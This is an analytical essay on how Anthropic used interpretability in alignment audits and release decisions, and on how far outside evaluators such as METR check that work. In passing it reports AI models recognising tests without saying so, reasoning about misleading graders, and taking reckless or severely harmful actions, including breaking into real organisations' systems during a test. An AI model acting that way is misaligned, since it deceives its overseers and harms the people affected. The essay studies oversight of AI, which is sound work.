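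The goal was to keep the public constitution up to date and check samples of training data against it, and to run alignment assessments that used both interpretability and other techniques. Anthropic would "aim to use interpretability in particular" to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also thoroughly test its arguments about alignment, probably by auditing models it had deliberately made misaligned.

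Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of the assessment that did not involve interpretability and only moderate confidence in those that did. The reason it gave was that using interpretability on its newest models risked "taking longer than initial release dates".

A behavioural auditor can start questioning a new model at once, but a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder must first be trained on the model's own activations. In a hypothetical case where Anthropic plans to release a model 30 days after training ends, a 20-day behavioural audit would finish in time, but an interpretability team that needed 15 days to build its tools and 20 to use them would finish five days late.

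Anthropic could then delay the release, publish with the analysis unfinished, or build the tools earlier on a snapshot from training. The third option is practical, and much of the white-box work on Mythos 5.1 used an early version. But results from a snapshot may not hold for the finished model.

The goal did not specify whether Anthropic should delay a release if the interpretability analysis was unfinished. Anthropic committed to applying its audit to any model significantly more capable than those in its previous Risk Report before releasing it publicly, and the audit was supposed to include interpretability. Read strictly, this meant that the release should wait for the analysis. But Anthropic had also warned that interpretability might not be ready in time, and it did not promise to postpone a release for that reason.

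The Responsible Scaling Officer could also let employees start using a new model for a limited time before its audit was finished, and Anthropic expected that the officer usually would. Anthropic would then have to finish the audit and seek a second approval "within a reasonable period of time", which it did not define. Its Risk Reports would examine these decisions.

A good argument for this exception is that internal use provides evidence about a model. But the clause could also allow the model to do real work, with opportunities for tampering, while the interpretability team was still looking for reasons not to trust it. Teams might also come to depend on the model before the second approval, which would make it harder to withdraw.

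Anthropic reduced this problem by introducing 24 hours of alignment testing before internal use of Mythos Preview, but that is too little time for much new interpretability work unless the tools are ready beforehand.

### How Anthropic retired the goal

Anthropic changed the goal once before the October 1 deadline. On July 10 it clarified when it had to update the public constitution, but left the wording on interpretability unchanged. It removed the goal from the Roadmap on October 19.

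In its statement that day, Anthropic reported some successes. It had kept the constitution public and up to date, and its automated assessments measured how well models followed it. Anthropic called interpretability "an important part" of its assessment methods and noted that all recent system cards included evidence from interpretability. An earlier Anthropic risk report, by contrast, had put such work under the heading "exploratory".

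Anthropic also acknowledged two shortfalls. It tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat again found nothing, so dropping the check looks sensible. The first shortfall matters more for interpretability, because deliberately planting problems in models is the main way to measure what a tool adds.

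In the statement, Anthropic did not say whether interpretability had met the goal of producing meaningful signal beyond behavioural methods, or how it would decide that. Interpretability evidence can appear in every system card and still only repeat what behavioural tests have shown, as it mostly did for Sonnet 5.

Anthropic marked the constitution goal as retired rather than completed, saying it wanted more time to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. It promised to publish more about its thinking. On the same day, it marked its goals for finding jailbreaks and for experimental security projects as completed, although it had left out part of the planned security work.

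As of November 24, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) had no new alignment goal. It listed five goals: one on security, one on safeguards against misuse, two on government policy, and one to record and monitor all of the company's critical AI development. The "Alignment" section contained only the notice of retirement and a promise to keep updating the constitution.

Further down the page, Anthropic still expected to be "consistently implementing systematic alignment audits" by the time its models could automate research, perhaps in early 2027. That passage doesn't mention interpretability. Twenty-two days after retiring the goal, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold for automated research.

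Anthropic describes the Roadmap as a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline makes people finish work that would otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. Interpretability work before a release is one example, because finishing it may delay a product. The company promises to try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to achieve it. Its explanation does not show whether that happened here. Anthropic may have found the goal too hard to meet or concluded that it measured the wrong things.

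The next Risk Report should help clarify this. The RSP requires each report to discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals Anthropic missed. Since the last one came out in August, the next is due by February 2027.

### The Roadmap goal and Amodei's goal

The Roadmap goal and Amodei's 2027 goal are both about using interpretability to find problems, but they share almost no wording.

| | Amodei's goal, April 2025 | Roadmap goal, February 2026 |
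|---|---|---|
| What interpretability does | "detect" | produce "signal" |
| How well | "reliably" | "meaningful" |
| How much it finds | "most model problems" | No amount given |
| Comparison with other methods | None | "beyond behavioral methods alone" |
| Ability or use | What interpretability "can" do | How Anthropic would "use" it in assessments |
| Date | By 2027 | October 1, 2026 |
| Who judges the result | Nobody named | Anthropic, in public |

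The Roadmap goal is mostly weaker than the goal of detecting most model problems. It requires a signal rather than a detection, so interpretability may only need to tell auditors where to look, and one useful signal might be enough. But it is stricter in one respect, because it requires interpretability to add something to behavioural methods.

Meeting one goal would therefore not guarantee meeting the other. If a model has 100 problems and a behavioural audit finds 60, a white-box tool that found five of the other 40 would meet the Roadmap goal but detect just 5% of the problems. A tool that found 55 of the 60 already known would detect most of the problems but miss the Roadmap goal, because it found nothing new.

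Anthropic could reasonably argue that it had met the interpretability part of the Roadmap goal. White-box tools had revealed that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, the month it set the goal, sometimes recognised tests without saying so. If one such finding was enough, Anthropic had little reason to be only moderately confident. Its caution makes more sense if the hard part was producing such findings for every major new model before its release.

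## Whether the goal gives interpretability researchers influence over releases

Interpretability researchers have no vote on a release under Anthropic's rules, but Amodei's goal may have given them influence over the decision by making their work more important to the company.

### Four kinds of influence

Suppose that a week before a release, an interpretability researcher finds signs in the new model's activations that it deliberately does poor work on safety research. The researcher might influence the release in any of these ways:

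- A right to block would let the researcher stop the release until somebody had resolved the finding.
- A right to be consulted would oblige the executives to hear the researcher out, though they could still go ahead.
- Evidence that decision-makers rely on has influence of its own. Executives who trust the tool may change their minds without ever meeting the researcher.
- Personal standing depends on who the researcher is. A worried co-founder can ring the chief executive that evening and expect a serious hearing.

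Nobody on the interpretability team has a right to block a release. The closest they come to a right to be consulted is being able to comment on a draft Risk Report, which at least 200 of their colleagues can also do.

Olah has considerable personal standing as a co-founder and the team's research lead. He has had it since 2021, so it doesn't come from the goal, which was set in 2025. A successor hired from a university would not have it. Outsiders can't tell how Olah uses this standing, because the founders' conversations are private. The goal may help less senior researchers a little, since they can remind the chief executive of what he wrote.

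That leaves evidence as the kind of influence the goal could most plausibly increase.

### The argument that the goal brings influence

The argument has five premises:

1. The goal secures people, computing power and attention for interpretability.
2. The resulting tools produce evidence that nobody else has.
3. This evidence enters the documents that executives use when they decide on a release.
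4. The executives act on it.
5. A bad result, or a missing one, delays the release.

If all five premises were true, the researchers would have considerable influence without any formal power. But the argument depends on every premise, and even if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only about 33%.

The premise about resources is plausible but hard to test. A manager who wants more chips can point to a public promise by the chief executive, which most research managers can't do. But Anthropic was already calling the team "fast-growing" in April 2024, a year before the goal. Amodei also has great influence over the budget, so the goal and the money may both come from his long-standing belief in interpretability. In that case, the researchers would have had much the same resources without the goal.

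The premise that the tools produce unique evidence has better support, at least on one subject. White-box tools showed several times that a Claude model recognised a test without saying so, and this is the point on which Anthropic's safety argument is most open to criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the argument for Opus 4.6 in March and disagreed mainly about how well the alignment assessment detects existing problems. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

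METR recommended that Anthropic investigate evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply. White-box tools suit both tasks, so an executive who wants to answer METR's criticism has a reason to listen to the interpretability team. But a finding that a model recognises tests is mainly a reason to trust the test scores less. It doesn't show what the model would do outside a test, and an executive can respond more easily by admitting more uncertainty than by holding back a product.

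### How much of the August Risk Report rests on interpretability

The Risk Report of August 2026 is the most important document for the third premise, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve both the report and the plans that depend on it. Its argument about misalignment shows how much weight Anthropic gives each kind of evidence.

Anthropic divides misalignment into three groups: what it already knows about, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim and explains that Anthropic breaks down the risk from each group in the same way:

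risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

As an invented example, suppose the probability is 1%, the harm would be 1,000 units, and safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of it. The risk is 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.2 = 2 units. An audit that justified lowering the probability to 0.5% would halve the risk, but so would better security that cut the unprevented share to 10%. Interpretability in an audit mainly affects the probability estimate, so it competes with every measure that reduces the harm or the unprevented share.

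Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to plan and carry out harmful actions without anybody noticing. Anthropic bases this claim on tests in which models did badly at reasoning silently, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at well-chosen moments. These tests measure outputs, and Mowshowitz objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and hide its ability, though he finds some reassurance in evidence from natural language autoencoders.

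Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The report covers models up to July 15, and Mythos 5.2 has since proved much better than earlier Claude models at reasoning silently. The next Risk Report may therefore need other evidence that models aren't silently planning harm, and activations are the obvious place to look for it.

The claim closest to Amodei's goal is that severe, pervasive, undiscovered misalignment is very unlikely. The four arguments for it depend on interpretability to different degrees.

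| Argument | Kind of evidence | Dependence on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Claude models did not turn out to have such misalignment | Experience from use, and past audits | Slight |
| Training processes designed to go wrong did not easily produce it | Experiments on deliberately misaligned models | Apparently none |
| The training of these particular models was unlikely to produce it | Review of training tasks and data | Apparently none |
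| The alignment assessment did not find it | Behavioural audits, trial use by staff, white-box analysis | Partial |

The "slight" comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the corresponding argument for Mythos Preview in April. After arguing that earlier models had shown no warning signs of dangerous goals, Anthropic added that it was "further reassured" by a "limited amount" of white-box investigation of recent models. Anthropic also listed the evidence behind its estimate of Mythos Preview's alignment, including the alignment audit, trial use by staff, monitoring of the training data, experience with earlier models, and tests of covert capabilities, but the list had no separate entry for interpretability.

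Interpretability plays a supporting role in the release documents. Without the white-box evidence, three of the four arguments within the August argument would lose little or nothing. The alignment assessment would be weaker, mainly because it would be harder to tell how much evaluation awareness had distorted it. Anthropic might then have to write "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely", but the overall conclusion would probably hold.

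Anthropic defines misalignment in terms of what a finished science of interpretability would reveal, but it has to argue mostly by other means that its models are not misaligned. Under the definition, as Mowshowitz quotes it, a computation inside a model can count as misaligned even if nothing shows in the output. The test is whether a reasonable person would object if they fully understood the computation, perhaps with the help of "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

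White-box tools also contributed little to the August report's higher risk rating. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents, which it had found by searching transcripts.

### METR's criticisms

In METR's October review of the misalignment argument, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was low but questioned the method, according to Mowshowitz. The review was fairly lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report. They made minor changes to the review's wording and one part of its method in response to Anthropic's feedback, but kept all their conclusions.

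METR had reached a similarly mixed conclusion in March. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It is strange for a safety argument to rely partly on this evidence, which becomes available only after the release decision it is supposed to inform.

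The main disagreement about evaluation awareness is unresolved. In August, Anthropic argued that this awareness only partially undermines the alignment assessment, but listed as a limitation that it "may be more prevalent than we believe". Mowshowitz replies that a dangerous model would have the most reason to behave well when it recognised a test, so awareness matters most in the cases the assessment exists to catch. I think this objection is right and a good reason to want white-box evidence, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's current evidence is strong enough to settle the matter.

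### The review before internal use

Interpretability researchers have their clearest say before Anthropic's own staff start using a model. They took part in the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview at that stage. The August Risk Report has a section on this kind of review, and under the RSP Anthropic must keep to the risk-reducing measures it describes there or report noteworthy changes. This gives the researchers something close to a customary right to be consulted.

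A one-day review leaves time only for quick tools, such as the Jacobian lens, or for slow ones that the researchers have already built on an earlier snapshot. According to *Section 4a*, the first review missed concerning behaviours. A longer one might have caught them, but somebody would have had to argue for keeping a very useful model from the company's own engineers. By April, staff were using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data.

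### Whether a finding has ever changed a release

There appears to be no public case of Anthropic stopping, delaying or restricting a release because of an interpretability finding. The company has held models back several times in 2026, but gave other reasons.

| Decision | Main stated reason | Did Anthropic cite an interpretability finding? |
|---|---|---|
| April: Mythos Preview goes only to selected organisations | Its skill at hacking | No |
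| June: Mythos 5 goes to trusted partners, and the public gets Fable 5 | Powerful capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity | No |
| November 30: general release of new frontier models pauses | Misuse filters need to improve | No |
| November 30: training of the next model starts at least six weeks late | More time for security and alignment | No |

The restriction on Mythos Preview is the most informative case, because Anthropic's evidence about alignment favored release. In April it wrote that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released. It held the model back because of what users could do with its ability to find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. Researchers can measure that kind of danger with a capability test, without reading the model's activations. Amodei later named the delay of Mythos among the safety measures that had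 cost Anthropic most commercially.

White-box analysis of Mythos 5 produced the troubling finding that the model represented its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Anthropic reported this in the system card's summary but still released the model, in two versions. It said it made two because of the model's capabilities. The extra filters on one version, Fable, block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity but don't address recklessness in ordinary work.

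Amodei's November announcement comes closer to supporting the argument's last premise, because he wanted more time for alignment as well as security. But he said no incident had prompted the delay, and he did not attribute it to any particular finding. The extra weeks also come before Anthropic begins training the next model, so interpretability researchers can use them to improve their tools on current models but can't yet examine the new one.

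Even strong behavioural evidence does not necessarily stop a release. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, well below Mythos 5's rate. Anthropic called the rates for its newer models concerning, but it released Mythos 5.1 in September. The reasons included doubts about how far the simulation applied to the real world, and new monitors that reliably caught such behaviour. If an executive can respond to a clear behavioural result with better safeguards, they can do the same with a white-box result, which is usually less clear.

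It may also have been reasonable for the executives to go ahead. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that current assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any case. If executives would release a model after either a clean result or a mildly worrying one, the interpretability team has little influence however good its tools are. The team's influence should grow as models become more dangerous, because smaller doubts would then justify waiting.

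There may be cases even though none are public. If a white-box tool revealed something alarming in a snapshot, Anthropic might retrain the model, and outsiders would see only the improved version. Something like this may have happened on a small scale with Opus 4.6, where readings of the model's internals helped researchers trace answers in the wrong language to faulty training examples. Such a finding can improve the released model without affecting the decision to release it.

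Still, if Anthropic had delayed a release because of its own interpretability research, the public would probably have heard about it. The company publishes a good deal of embarrassing information about its models, and such a delay would be good publicity.

The effect of a missing result on a release is harder to judge, because every recent system card has included some interpretability evidence and there is no obvious case of a release going ahead without any. The researchers may still have had important work to finish when those models were released, and Anthropic never promised to wait for it.

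### How the goal could make releases easier

The goal could also have the opposite effect. If a company has announced that its tools will soon detect most problems, a clean result from those tools sounds like a good reason to release a model.

Suppose that executives think there is a 2% chance that a new model has a severe hidden problem. In the harder version of the hidden-objective game, auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded at most 15% of the time. An audit with that detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would have these effects:

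| Result of the audit | Chance of the problem if the detection rate is 15% | Chance if executives wrongly believe it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 2% | 2% |
| Clean | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Flagged | 5.8% | 25% |

A clean result from the weaker audit should barely lower the estimated risk. Executives who overestimated the tool would think the remaining risk was about a quarter of its real size. They would also take a flag too seriously, but further investigation could correct that mistake, while nobody is likely to investigate a clean result a week before a launch.

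The goal's wording gives researchers some protection from this pressure, because finding a new problem counts as progress towards it. But as the deadline approaches, somebody will have to say whether the tools are reliable. Amodei never set a pass mark, so the team could declare success on favourable evidence, and the company would have commercial reasons not to object.

There is no public evidence that anyone at Anthropic has pressed interpretability researchers for a clean result. But pressure can work without instructions. Mowshowitz points out that people who know what they will measure are likely to manage it, perhaps without intending to. Anthropic had Claude review the August risk assessment, and that review raised the same concern. (Claude is hardly a disinterested reviewer of whether Claude is safe, though in this case it was arguing against its maker's confidence.)

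In its April risk assessment, Anthropic argued that if earlier models, including Opus 4.6, had been pursuing dangerous goals, it would have expected to see warning signs. It had seen none, and the limited white-box work added to its reassurance. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk".

But an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real organisations' systems during a test in January, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. The model was recklessly pursuing an assigned task, so the incident doesn't refute the claim about dangerous goals, but it does undermine the reasoning, because Anthropic treated the absence of warning signs as evidence when it had missed a serious one. The white-box work had not revealed the incident either, and in April that work made the argument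 sound stronger.

Other evidence available that spring should have made a clean result less persuasive. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz accepted that a severe problem would be hard to hide from so many different tests. But he thought a misaligned model would pass them all with fairly simple strategies if it settled on those strategies during training before anybody noticed. He thought Anthropic's test with a deliberately misaligned model confirmed this.

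### Whether publication and outside evaluators limit the pressure

Defenders of the goal can reply that outsiders can judge some of Anthropic's interpretability work because the company publishes it. Its system cards have reported that models recognise tests without saying so, reason about misleading a grader and represent their own actions as transgressions. A team whose purpose was to reassure people would have left these findings out. Publication also makes exaggeration risky, because other researchers can compare a confident statement with what the model does later, as happened with Anthropic's first account of the cybersecurity incidents.

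Outside evaluators could go further, because they may see evidence that Anthropic can't publish. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the evaluators have company equipment, office space, and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

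The first result of this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to take METR's word for what that evidence implies.

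METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic about whether the July models might already have crossed the threshold for automated research. Five days after METR published its view, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The timing suggests that an outside evaluator can at least make an optimistic conclusion harder to maintain, though it doesn't prove that METR changed anyone's mind.

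*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and could lose any authority it has if Anthropic chose to take it away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with the stricter rules for accountants, who would often have to withdraw from an audit over such ties.

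The criticism that embedded evaluators lack authority is hard to dispute. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners, but bank examiners have government authority. If METR publishes a criticism, Anthropic can still release the model the next day. The criticism that METR is too close to Anthropic is weaker, because METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, although people with fewer ties might have disagreed more often or more sharply.

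Some of these weaknesses have practical remedies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, cover areas including model alignment, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also ask for outside reviews, but Mowshowitz notes that it did not request a review of the August report.

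Interpretability results are especially hard for outsiders to check. Anyone with access to a released model can repeat many behavioural tests, but repeating a white-box test requires the model's weights or activations, which Anthropic keeps private. Outsiders can try the same tools on open models, as Nanda's group did with the Jacobian lens, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic has interpreted Claude's internals correctly. An embedded evaluator could check this by running the tools on the new model before its release, including on transcripts that Anthropic's researchers had not chosen.
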